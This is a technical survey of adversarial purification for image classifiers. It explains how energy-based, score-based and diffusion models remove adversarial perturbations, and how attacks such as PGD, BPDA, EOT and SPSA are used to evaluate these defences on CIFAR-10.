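# Adversarial purification with energy-based, score-based and diffusion models

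## What is adversarial purification, and how is it tested?

Adversarial purification defends an image classifier against inputs that someone has altered to fool it. Each image first passes through a generative model, a neural network that has learned from many examples what ordinary images look like. This model changes the image to look more like an ordinary one, and the classifier then labels the result. The aim is to remove the alteration while keeping the content of the image.

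Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, write purification and classification as two functions, $\hat{x} = f(x)$ and $y = g(\hat{x})$, where $f$ is the purifier and $g$ is the classifier. "Purifier" means both the generative model and the procedure for sampling from it, because the same model can be sampled in several ways and the choice matters a lot.

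### Perturbations, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Colour values in an image are usually stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, and lets the attacker change every value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, in either direction. A person would hardly see the difference, but it is enough to ruin an ordinary classifier. In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) trained one that correctly labelled 95.30% of the untouched test images but none of them after an attack of this size.

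The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can change an image. The figure 8/255 is an ℓ∞ budget, which caps the largest change to any single value but lets the attacker change all of them. An ℓ2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the usual ℓ2 budget for it is 0.5. Within that budget, the attacker can change one value by half the full range, or every value by about 0.009. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget. The two budgets therefore allow different attacks, and a defence can do well under one and badly under the other. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

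Clean accuracy, also called standard or natural accuracy, is the share of unattacked images that the whole system, including the purifier, labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a particular attack with a particular budget. An attack can fail because the defence is good or because the attack is poor, and we can't tell which from robust accuracy alone. Apart from sampling error, the measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the system's accuracy against the best attack within that budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can work.

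### Purification beside adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked examples that the training procedure generates as it goes along. Formally, it looks for classifier weights $\phi$ that solve

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L\big(g_{\phi}(x'),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $B(x)$ is the set of images within the budget around $x$, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier is. The inner maximum is the worst attack on each image, and the outer minimum fits the classifier to those worst cases. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training uses whatever some chosen attack finds.

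In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The well-known model of Madry and colleagues had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. The strongest model they tested at this budget, which Carmon and colleagues had trained with additional data, reached 89.69% and 59.53%. Any purifier has to be compared with results like these, rather than with the zero robust accuracy of an undefended classifier.

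Adversarially trained networks may stay vulnerable to classes of attack they did not see in training, as Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) note in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*. Athalye and colleagues make the same point about networks trained only on ℓ∞ examples. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) still list adversarial training's dependence on the training perturbations, the extra training it requires and its frequent loss of accuracy on clean inputs as reasons to seek another defence.

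A purifier's design avoids these problems, or at least moves them elsewhere. Its designers train it on ordinary images, without attacks or the classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, stress that this lets a purifier protect an existing classifier, with no retraining, against threats that nobody anticipated. Yoon and colleagues add that the purifier doesn't necessarily need class labels either. They also expect purification to harm clean accuracy less than adversarial training does, since the classifier stays unchanged. This is uncertain, because a process strong enough to erase a perturbation can also erase the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. Purification also moves computation from training to use, because every image must go through the purifier before the classifier labels it.

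Other defences also process the image before it reaches the classifier, for instance with JPEG compression or random resizing. Purification differs by using a generative model. In early versions, Defense-GAN (2018) used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and PixelDefend (2018) used an autoregressive model, which predicts an image one pixel at a time.

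### Energy, score and diffusion

Later purifiers use three closely related kinds of model. All three start from a probability density $p(x)$ over images, which is high for images that resemble the training data and low for others. If a perturbation pushes an image into a region of low density, moving the image back towards high density might undo the damage.

An energy-based model gives every image a single number, its energy $E(x)$, with low energy meaning high probability:

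$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the total probability equal to one. Computing it would mean integrating over all possible images, which is hopeless, but purification doesn't need it. Take the logarithm of both sides and differentiate with respect to the image. The constant drops out, and what remains is

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = -\nabla_x E(x)$$

The left-hand side is the score. For each colour value in the image, it gives the direction and strength of the change that would make the image more probable. Suppose each image had only one value, and the values of clean images followed a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The energy would be $(x-0.5)^2/0.02$ and the score $-(x-0.5)/0.01$. If an attacker moves the value from 0.50 to 0.53, the score changes from zero to −3, which points back down towards 0.5. Real images have thousands of values that depend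 on one another in complicated ways, so a neural network has to learn the function.

Purification with an energy-based model uses Langevin sampling. The purifier starts from the attacked image and takes many small steps down the energy gradient, typically more than a thousand, adding a little Gaussian noise at each step.

Yoon and colleagues train a network $s(x)$ to output the score directly, without an energy function. To train it by denoising, they add Gaussian noise of known size $\sigma$ to a clean image $x$, producing $\tilde{x}$, and adjust the network until $\tilde{x} + \sigma^2 s(\tilde{x})$ is close to $x$. The learned score replaces $-\nabla_x E(x)$ in the purification steps. Their purifier also adds noise to the image once, before the steps begin, so that the noise "screens out" the much smaller perturbation and the image looks more like the noisy ones the network was trained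 on.

A diffusion model extends this to a range of noise levels. Its forward process repeatedly shrinks the image slightly and adds Gaussian noise, until almost only noise is left. Its reverse process removes the noise step by step, using a learned score for each level. Running the reverse process from pure noise generates a new image. DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, starts from the attacked image, runs the forward process partway, and then runs the reverse process to get a clean-looking image.

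All three families use the score, but they differ in how they obtain it and in when and how much noise they add. The boundaries between them are loose enough that researchers disagree on how to classify some systems. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, count the score-network purifier of Yoon and colleagues as diffusion-based, while Nie and colleagues describe it as a variant of Langevin sampling.

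### Why a purifier is hard to test

Most attacks use gradients. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual method, the attacker computes how the classifier's loss changes with each value of the image, changes the image slightly to raise the loss, brings the result back within the budget, and repeats. Against a classifier alone, this takes little compute and works very well. With a purifier in front, the attacker needs the gradient of the whole system, and the test result depends heavily on whether the tester obtained it.

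A meaningful test uses an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know everything about the classifier and the defence except the random draws that the defence will make at test time, and the attacker still knows the distribution of those draws. It is much easier to pass a test in which the attack is designed to fool the classifier alone and the tester then checks whether the purifier repairs the image.

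The purifier's randomness is one obstacle for an attacker. Yuezhang and Wei ran the same image through a diffusion purifier many times with fresh noise, and the directions in which the purifier moved the image had an average correlation of only 0.22. When they fixed the noise and varied the image within the limits set for an attacker, the correlation was 0.93. They estimate that the purifier's randomness affects its output about 170 times as much as the variation in the input does. A gradient that an attacker computes from a single run therefore applies mostly to that run.

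The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages over many random runs to measure the defence's average behaviour and give the attacker a gradient that doesn't depend on a single run. Hill and colleagues argue that scoring should also average over many runs. When their purifier averaged about 10 runs, the predicted labels of many images changed from one test to the next, but the same images were consistently classified correctly at about 150 runs. Scoring such an image on a few unlucky runs would count a chance error as a successful attack.

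*DiffBreak*, a 2025 re-evaluation of diffusion purifiers, describes the opposite error. If a test purifies each attacked image only once, it may count the defence as successful even though a real attacker could resubmit the same image until the purifier fails. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different systems. Hill and colleagues average 150 runs per image, while the problem in *DiffBreak* arises when an operator runs the purifier once and lets people retry. Yuezhang and Wei argue that even EOT leaves the attacker with poor gradients, and that part of the measured robustness therefore comes from the difficulty of the search. They separate that part from the robustness that remains when the random draws are fixed. Researchers still disagree about how a fair test should treat randomness.

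The other obstacle is that a purifier may call its network dozens or even thousands of times per image. Ordinary gradient computation stores the intermediate results of every call, so the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of calls, as Nie and colleagues note. Long chains of computation can also make gradients shrink towards zero or blow up, as Athalye and colleagues describe. Testers can save memory by recomputing intermediate results when they need them, as in *ADBM* (2024), or by attacking through a shortened version of the denoising process, as Lee and Kim do. Both methods still take a lot of computation. Lee and Kim use 200 attack steps with 20 random runs at each step, or 4,000 purifications for one image, each with a gradient. They therefore test on 512 images instead of the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. With a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error for 512 images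 is about 2 percentage points, so small gaps between separately tested defences are weak evidence that one is better.

In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the purifier as normal but replaces its gradient with that of a simpler function, often the identity, as though purification had left the image unchanged. BPDA therefore tests whether an attack can succeed with only a rough approximation of the purifier's gradient. The PixelDefend paper dismissed attacks through the whole system as too difficult and claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% with BPDA. Low accuracy under BPDA is strong evidence against a defense, but high accuracy proves less because the approximation may be poor for that purifier.

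Testers can also overestimate robustness by choosing weak attacks or tuning them badly, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two are improved versions of PGD, one looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and one searches at random without gradients. On 49 published models without randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13. Its version for random defences leaves out the smallest-change attack, averages 20 gradients at each step and reports the mean of five runs. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test that any new defence should pass. Both AutoAttack and BPDA have turned out to be too weak for testing diffusion purifiers. Lee and Kim got markedly lower robust accuracies from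 PGD with EOT and gradients taken directly through the purification process.

Some testing failures are visible in the results. Athalye and colleagues suggest removing the perturbation budget, since an attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed. If robust accuracy then stays above zero, the attack is flawed, and the accuracy it measured at 8/255 is unreliable.

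## How does Langevin sampling from an energy-based model remove a perturbation?

An energy-based model purifies an image by running a long random walk from it, which drifts towards images of lower energy. If the walk goes on long enough, its endpoint no longer depends on its starting point, so the perturbation no longer affects the result. However, a walk this long also loses the content of the image, which the purifier has to keep.

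### Training the energy and running the chain

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the energy network so that the density $p(x) = e^{-E(x)}/Z$ fits the training images. The loss is the average negative log-probability of those images, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x^+ \sim \text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x^+)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x^- \sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x^-)\big]$$

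A step against this gradient lowers the energy of real images $x^+$ and raises the energy of images $x^-$ that the model generates. The second term comes from the constant $Z$, and without it the network could give every image a low energy.

Langevin sampling produces the images $x^-$, and purification uses the same update:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla_x E(x_k) + \tau z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 for every colour value, and $\tau$ sets the step size. A sequence of these steps is a Langevin chain, which starts from the attacked image when used for purification. Hill and colleagues use $\tau = 0.01$ and 1,500 steps. The noise in one step is therefore about a third of the size of an 8/255 perturbation, while the update multiplies the energy gradient by only 0.00005.

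In the earlier example of an image with a single value, clean values follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and an attacker has moved the value from 0.50 to 0.53. In the first step, the gradient pulls the value back by 0.00015, and the noise moves it by about 0.01 in a random direction. One step does almost nothing useful, but over many steps the pull keeps its direction while the noise averages out. On average, each step removes 0.5% of the remaining offset from the mean, which leaves 95% of it after 10 steps, 61% after 100 and 0.05% after 1,500. Over the same 1,500 steps, the noise spreads the value across the whole bell curve. This removes the perturbation, but it would also remove the information that a clean value had been 0.60.

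Unlike in this example, the energy for real images has many separate valleys, and a chain can stay in one for a long time. The gradient also matters more, because without it the noise from 1,500 steps would add up to a standard deviation of about 0.39 in every colour value, enough to obscure the image.

### Short runs gave little protection

Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues (2018), in *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*, ran Langevin sampling with a denoising autoencoder instead of an energy network. They trained the autoencoder to restore noisy images and estimated the score from the difference between its output and its input. In one of their examples, an attacker had altered a handwritten 6 so that the classifier read it as an 8. Plain Langevin sampling removed the pattern for the 8, but the classifier read the resulting image as a 5. The chain had moved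 to a nearby region of high density that belonged to another digit.

To remedy this, they added a classification term to the autoencoder's training. The estimated score then becomes an average over the classes, weighted by how probable each class is for the current image. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the defended classifier kept at least 82.48% accuracy under six attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it kept only 0.48% under PGD at 8/255. An adversarially trained classifier kept 32.86% in the same test, and putting the purifier in front of it raised this by one percentage point.

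Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, trained a network, later called IGEBM, with a separate energy for each class. To classify an image, they ran 10 Langevin steps from it under each class's energy, keeping the chain within 0.03 of the input, and chose the class with the lowest final energy. Hill and colleagues object that this limit preserves part of the perturbation however many steps the chain takes. The limit is about the size of an 8/255 perturbation, so the chain could just about get back to the clean image, but it can't wander far enough to become independent of its starting point.

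Grathwohl and colleagues (2020) built the joint energy-based model (JEM) and sampled without such a boundary. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (Korst and Asadulaev, 2022) describes JEM as reinterpreting a classifier as an energy-based model of images and labels together, so one network is both the classifier and the energy-based model.

Hill and colleagues instead trained a small energy network on unlabelled images and put it in front of a separate, ordinary classifier. They compared all three systems on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack on the classifier alone, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

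| System | Classifier alone | 10 Langevin steps | 1,500 Langevin steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | 95.30% / 0.00% | 95.86% / 0.01% | 84.12% / 78.91% |
| IGEBM | 47.14% / 32.19% | 48.85% / 36.74% | 48.7% / 37.5% |
| JEM | 92.82% / 9.29% | 90.93% / 12.55% | 75.5% / 23.8% |

The IGEBM and JEM figures for 1,500 steps come from 1,000 images. Ten steps hardly help any of the systems. IGEBM has most of its robustness before sampling begins, and its clean accuracy is below 50%. With 1,500 steps, JEM gains about 14 points of robustness but loses 17 points of clean accuracy.

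The original IGEBM and JEM evaluations computed attack gradients through the Langevin steps, but Hill and colleagues found that their simpler attack, which ignores the sampling, was at least as effective. Du and Mordatch had also noticed that PGD worked less well when it included the sampling. An attacker with more information shouldn't do worse, so the gradients through the sampling were probably unreliable.

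### Why long runs need special training

The three systems produce very different images after a long run. Hill and colleagues show that long runs of IGEBM and JEM produce oversaturated images that a classifier trained on ordinary photographs can't label reliably. Nijkamp and colleagues (2020) had found that training an energy-based model usually leads to this result. Short runs produce realistic images, but other images have the lowest energy, and longer runs eventually reach them. They called training "convergent" when it makes the images from short and long runs look alike.

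Hill and colleagues found a way to get convergent training with about a fifth of the computation. Their procedure keeps a bank of generated images, which start as pure noise. For each batch, it takes some images from the bank, runs them through 100 Langevin steps, uses the results as $x^-$ in the training gradient, and returns them to the bank. For the first 50,000 batches, it updates the weights with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each weight and quickly gives realistic short runs. For the remaining 100,000 batches, it uses plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a low learning rate, which slowly makes the long runs realistic too.

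Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) explain in *EBM Life Cycle* that a low learning rate lets training correct the energy at places that only long Langevin runs reach. An image in the bank has been through thousands of Langevin steps, but each set of 100 used a different version of the network. With a low learning rate, the weights barely change between batches, so those versions are almost the same and the image's history is close to one long run of the current model.

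Hill and colleagues also trained the same network with Adam throughout. Its long runs produced oversaturated images, and the defence reached neither high clean accuracy nor high robust accuracy. Since the architecture was the same, this is good evidence that the training method caused the difference. The balance between noise and gradient also matters. Reducing the noise in each step made the images oversaturated, and increasing it made them noisy. Images looked realistic only in a narrow range around the standard setting.

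### Losing the perturbation but keeping the class

Langevin sampling is memoryless in the sense that, in the limit of many small steps, the chain's distribution approaches $p(x)$ from any starting image. With enough steps, no trace of the perturbation can therefore remain. Hill and colleagues put more weight on this theorem than on the sampler's tendency to move images toward lower energy, where they are more probable, because they found that attacked images have only marginally higher energy than natural ones.

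Full mixing would also erase the image's class, so an attacked picture of a ship would be as likely to end up as a frog as any other starting image would. Hill and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on a second property, metastability. A metastable chain moves freely within one valley of the energy for a long time before it crosses into another. If a valley contains many variations of similar ships, the chain can scramble the fine details, including the perturbation, while the image remains a ship. This only works if the valleys match the classes that the classifier has learned. Hill and colleagues report that the valleys of a convergent model do match them, with no change to the classifier.

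The defence therefore depends on stopping after the chain has mixed within a valley but before it leaves. To find that point, Hill and colleagues varied the number of steps on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a reduced version of their BPDA attack. Robustness was almost zero with 100 steps or fewer, then rose gradually and levelled off at around 2,000. They chose 1,500 steps as a compromise between robust accuracy, clean accuracy and the amount of computation.

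The curve fits the theory, and so does the loss of clean accuracy. By 1,500 steps clean accuracy has dropped by 11 points, either because some chains have crossed into another class or because they have blurred details that the classifier needs. The memoryless theorem describes a limit that no practical run reaches, and Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their samples always depend to some extent on the starting image. The theorem makes it plausible that a perturbation fades, but it can't guarantee that 1,500 steps are enough.

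Their follow-up work, *EBM Life Cycle*, suggests that the limit may not matter much. The earlier model could sample stably for 100,000 steps or more, but the defence needed fewer than 2,000. The new training method replaces 5% of the images returning to the bank with fresh ones from a fixed generator. At 100 steps per batch, a chain runs for 2,000 steps on average before it is replaced. The model therefore has to produce realistic samples only over roughly that many steps, and later samples can be unrealistic. This made training feasible on ImageNet, where the paper reports the first defence with an energy-based model. If a model with a wrong long-run distribution can still purify images, the purification happens in the intermediate range, which the paper puts at roughly 1,000 to 3,000 steps.

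Hill and colleagues offer chaos as another explanation. In a chaotic system, two nearby starting points move apart exponentially fast. They measured this rate for their sampler and found that its normal noise level lies just inside the chaotic range. A small change to the attacked image then has unpredictable effects many steps later, which should make gradients nearly useless to an attacker using BPDA. This would make a good attack hard to find, but it is no reason to think that the chain erases a perturbation, since chaos amplifies small differences.

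### Judging a random defence by its average

Because labels can change from run to run, Hill and colleagues define their defended classifier as an average:

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(T(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} f(\hat{x}_h)$$

In this formula, $T(x)$ is the random result of purifying $x$, the images $\hat{x}_h$ are separate purified copies, and $f$ gives the classifier's raw scores for each class. The system labels the image with the class that has the highest average score. The exact average $F$ is not random, so a given perturbation either fools it or does not. EOT attacks also target $F$.

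The longer an attack runs, the more chances the system has to make a random error. Hill and colleagues' attack takes 50 steps from each of five random starts, so it tries about 250 altered images for every original. If the system labelled each one correctly on average but made a random error 1% of the time, it would have a 92% chance of making at least one error in 250 tries. To rule out such errors without too much computation, Hill and colleagues compute gradients from 15 chains and use 150 to check any attack that appears to succeed.

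Averaging over many chains is a sensible way to measure $F$, but $F$ is also a better classifier than a single run. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports 75.88% clean accuracy with one chain and 84.51% with an average of 50, for a closely related model. The averaging is therefore part of the defence, and reaching the published accuracy takes 150 chains of 1,500 steps, or 225,000 Langevin steps per image.

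### Robust accuracy with and without the full gradient

The 78.91% in the table is for an attacker who ignores the purifier. Under BPDA with EOT, on the full CIFAR-10 test set, Hill and colleagues measured 54.90% accuracy at the same budget. They list 45.8% for the standard adversarially trained model of Madry and colleagues, and 56.43% and 62.5% for two stronger ones, all under PGD. Under ℓ2 attacks, their purifier outperformed both the standard model and the strongest of the three at larger budgets, but the adversarially trained models had been trained only on ℓ∞ attacks.

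With the same settings, the purifier had 92.23% clean accuracy and 67.55% robust accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, clean accuracy was only 51.66%. Hill and colleagues suggest that more stable sampling would help when classification depends on precise details.

All of these robust accuracies for the purifier rest on BPDA, which treats the purifier's gradient as the identity. Differentiating one Langevin step shows what that leaves out:

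$$\frac{\partial x_{k+1}}{\partial x_k} = I - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla_x^2 E(x_k)$$

The second term contains the second derivative of the energy. Hill and colleagues built their network with leaky ReLU activations, which are functions made of two straight lines, so the energy is piecewise linear and its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The exact gradient of a step therefore equals the identity, and an attacker who computed it would learn nothing more than BPDA provides. The chain still responds to its starting point, because the slope changes whenever the image crosses from one linear piece to another, but the gradient omits those changes.

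Du, Hill and Cai trained the same architecture with a smooth version of the activation, which gives the attacker a usable second derivative. They then computed the full gradient through all 1,500 steps, recomputing intermediate results to save memory. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 6.08% under this attack, compared with 49.80% under BPDA with EOT on the same network. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it was 41.76% under the full-gradient attack and 73.13% under BPDA with EOT.

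Sampling error on the 510 test images can't account for a gap of more than 40 points. A better objection is that Du, Hill and Cai broke a retrained network, while the original still keeps about 53.5% accuracy under BPDA with EOT. But smoothing an activation function seems unlikely to destroy real protection. The two versions have almost the same clean accuracy and similar results under BPDA. More likely, the original was hard to attack because its gradients were uninformative. Running the images that fool the smooth version through the original would test this directly.

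This result counts against the theory as well as the published figure. If 1,500 steps erased the influence of a small perturbation, no choice of perturbation could have brought accuracy down to 6%. Chaos also didn't prevent the attack, which averaged its gradients over 20 chains. Metastability may partly explain the attack's success. The chain keeps the class because its end still depends on its start, and an attacker with a good gradient can use that dependence to steer most of the chains towards another class.

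Yoon and colleagues thought Hill and colleagues' method succeeded mainly because of its long Langevin run. Their own purifier instead took a few deterministic steps along a learned score.

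## How did score networks shorten purification to a few steps?

A Langevin chain needs small steps because its theory holds only in the limit of small steps. A network trained to remove noise allows much longer steps, because its output gives the direction back towards clean images and, when multiplied by the noise variance, the distance too. Yoon and colleagues built a purifier on such a network in 2021. Later methods use the same kind of network to define the target image, then search for it by optimisation.

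### The one-step denoising formula

Denoising score matching is the training by denoising mentioned earlier, in which the network $s$ learns from noisy copies $\tilde{x}$ of clean images $x$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big\|s(\tilde{x}) - \nabla_{\tilde{x}}\log q(\tilde{x}\mid x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $q(\tilde{x}\mid x)$ is the density of the noisy copy given the clean image. For Gaussian noise, the gradient inside the loss equals $(x-\tilde{x})/\sigma^2$, which is an arrow from the noisy image to the clean one, divided by the variance. Computing this target takes one subtraction. Training therefore needs neither the constant $Z$ nor the Langevin chains that make energy-based models slow to train.

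Many clean images could have produced the same noisy copy. With a squared-error loss, the best output is the average of all the arrows, weighted by how probable each clean image is. This average turns out to be the score of the noisy images. To see why, write their density as $p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \int q(\tilde{x}\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx$ and differentiate:

$$\nabla p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \int \frac{x-\tilde{x}}{\sigma^2}\,q(\tilde{x}\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

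Dividing both sides by $p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$ turns the left into the score and the right into an average over the clean images that could lie behind $\tilde{x}$. Rearranging gives the one-step denoising formula, which statisticians know as Tweedie's formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid\tilde{x}] = \tilde{x} + \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$$

The best guess at the clean image is the noisy image plus the variance times the score.

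In the earlier example of an image with one value, clean values have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and an attacker has moved the value from 0.50 to 0.53. If we add noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ and draw +0.20, the value becomes 0.73. Noisy values have variance $0.01 + 0.0625 = 0.0725$, so the score at 0.73 is $-0.23/0.0725$, or about −3.17. Multiplying by the noise variance, 0.0625, gives a correction of −0.198 and a denoised value of 0.532. Without the attack, the same draw would have led to 0.528, so one step has cut the effect of the perturbation from 0.03 to 0.004.

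But it has also cut everything else by the same factor. A clean value of 0.60 would come out at 0.514 on average. Real images lose less because their values vary together. For Gaussian data, the formula keeps a fraction $v/(v+\sigma^2)$ of any offset, where $v$ is the variance of clean images in that direction. If clean images have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, such as the overall brightness of a large region, 94% of an offset survives. If their standard deviation is 0.01, as it might be for an unnatural pattern of flickering pixels, 0.16% survives. A denoiser should therefore remove perturbations that look like noise and let through those that resemble natural variation. An attacker who can compute gradients through the denoiser will look for the second kind.

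Yoon and colleagues chose this training method because purification uses only the gradient. An energy-based model learns the energy and gets the gradient by differentiating it, so a small error in the energy can come with a large error in the gradient.

### Adaptive Denoising Purification

Yoon and colleagues call their method Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP). It adds noise to the input once and then takes steps without further noise:

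$$x_0 = x' + \varepsilon, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha_t\,s_\theta(x_t)$$

Here $x'$ is the possibly attacked image and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25, about eight times the 8/255 budget. The value 0.25 comes from a rule of thumb that divides the median distance between pairs of images by the square root of the number of colour values.

Yoon and colleagues left noise out of the later steps mainly for empirical reasons. Classification accuracy rose much faster than with Langevin updates, although they acknowledge that convergence is not guaranteed. Dropping the noise helped short runs of a conventionally trained energy-based model only slightly, so the new training method seems to matter more. Without noise, the updates also lose the memoryless property that Hill and colleagues relied on, because a deterministic path depends entirely on its starting point. Only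 the initial noise can then hide the perturbation.

The step size $\alpha_t$ is hard to set because it depends on how much noise is still in the image, which is unknown after a few steps. The network was trained on 232 noise levels, with standard deviations from 50 down to about 0.008, but it does not receive the level as an input. Its output $s_\theta$ is the score multiplied by the noise standard deviation $\sigma$, which keeps outputs similar in size across levels. A full denoising step would therefore use $\alpha_t = \sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the remaining noise.

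ADP estimates it from the network. Suppose that near $x_t$ the output behaves as it would for a Gaussian centred on some clean image $\mu$, so that $s_\theta(x_t) \approx -(x_t-\mu)/\sigma_t$. A step then changes the remaining offset to

$$x_{t+1}-\mu = \Big(1-\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\Big)(x_t-\mu)$$

Setting $\alpha_t = \lambda\sigma_t$ removes a fraction $\lambda$ of the offset. To find $\sigma_t$, the purifier makes a tiny trial move to $x^{+} = x_t + \delta s_\theta(x_t)$. Write $u$ for the network's output at $x_t$ and $u^{+}$ for its output at $x^{+}$. By the same approximation, $u^{+} \approx (1-\delta/\sigma_t)\,u$. Taking the inner product with $u$ and solving for $\sigma_t$ gives

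$$\alpha_t = \lambda\sigma_t \approx \frac{\lambda\delta}{1-(u\cdot u^{+})/(u\cdot u)}$$

Yoon and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. If the output shrinks by 0.01% over the trial move, the estimated noise is 0.1 and the step size is 0.005. Each step takes two network evaluations and removes about 5% of the offset, so the offset halves in about 14 steps. The Langevin chain in the earlier one-value example needed about 138 steps.

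A run ends after a maximum number of steps, or earlier if it meets a threshold of 0.001. The paper's text applies this threshold to the step size, but its pseudocode applies it to the length of the network's output. The step size is more plausible, since a step size of 0.001 means the estimated remaining noise has fallen to 0.02. Output lengths are far larger, and elsewhere the paper uses a length of 25 to separate natural from attacked images.

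Because the initial noise is random, ADP purifies ten copies of the image and averages the classifier's probabilities. Robust accuracy rose with the number of copies up to ten and then stayed level.

### Results under BPDA and SPSA

Yoon and colleagues tested ADP on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They call this an ℓ2 budget once in the text but label it ℓ∞ in the tables, which also fits the attacks they describe. They compared ADP with a version that adds no initial noise.

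| Test | Initial noise 0.25 | No initial noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 86.14% | 90.60% |
| BPDA | 70.01% | 76.87% |
| BPDA variant that also shrinks the network's output | 70.61% | 80.81% |
| BPDA variant that also shrinks the purifier's correction | 78.39% | 80.58% |
| SPSA | 80.80% | 47.6% |

For the noisy version, every BPDA attack also used EOT, with 15 noisy copies per step. The two variants of BPDA search for an image that fools the classifier and that the purifier leaves unchanged, but they worked less well than plain BPDA.

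SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) needs no gradients from the defence. The attacker shifts all the colour values slightly up or down in a random pattern, submits the image, submits another with the opposite shifts, and compares the losses. Averaging over many patterns estimates the gradient of the whole system, including the purifier. Yoon and colleagues used 1,280 queries for this.

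Without initial noise, SPSA lowered accuracy to 47.6%, while BPDA lowered it only to 76.87%. SPSA did better with less information, so the identity that BPDA used must have been a poor approximation of the purifier's gradient. The noise-free purifier's true robust accuracy is at most 47.6%. Anyone who had run only BPDA would have overestimated it and concluded that the initial noise does harm.

SPSA is the weaker attack with noise, possibly because the noise screens out perturbations. But the noise also disturbs SPSA itself, which compares losses from two queries that now differ in their random draws as well as in the image. The 80.80% accuracy under SPSA is therefore weak evidence about the purifier. The lowest accuracy in each column is 70.01% with noise and 47.6% without, so noise appears to raise robust accuracy by 22 points and lower clean accuracy by 4.5. Part of the gap may come from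 the step sizes, since the adaptive rule worked badly without noise and Yoon and colleagues tuned that version's steps by hand.

Results at other noise levels give another reason to distrust the 76.87% accuracy measured without noise. With initial noise of 0.05, not much larger than the perturbation, accuracy under BPDA with EOT was only 6.08%. It would be very odd for a purifier to resist BPDA well with no noise, fail with a little, and recover with more. BPDA more likely failed to find attacks that existed in the noise-free case.

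The 70.01% also depended on the attack. Accuracy fell from 76.46% to 67.60% when the attacker used 50 noisy copies per step instead of one, and Lee and Kim later measured 33.48% with gradients taken directly through the purifier.

ADP lowers clean accuracy by about ten points compared with the bare classifier, and Yoon and colleagues tried to recover them with a detector. The network's output is usually longer for attacked images than for natural ones, so the system adds noise of 0.25 when the length exceeds 25 and noise of 0.05 otherwise. Clean accuracy rose to 95.74%, with 69.85% robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT, but that attack does not target the detector. An attacker who kept the length below 25 would face the system with noise of 0.05, which had 6.08% accuracy under the same attack. The variant of BPDA that shrinks the network's output comes close to doing this, but the paper reports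 no result for it against the detector.

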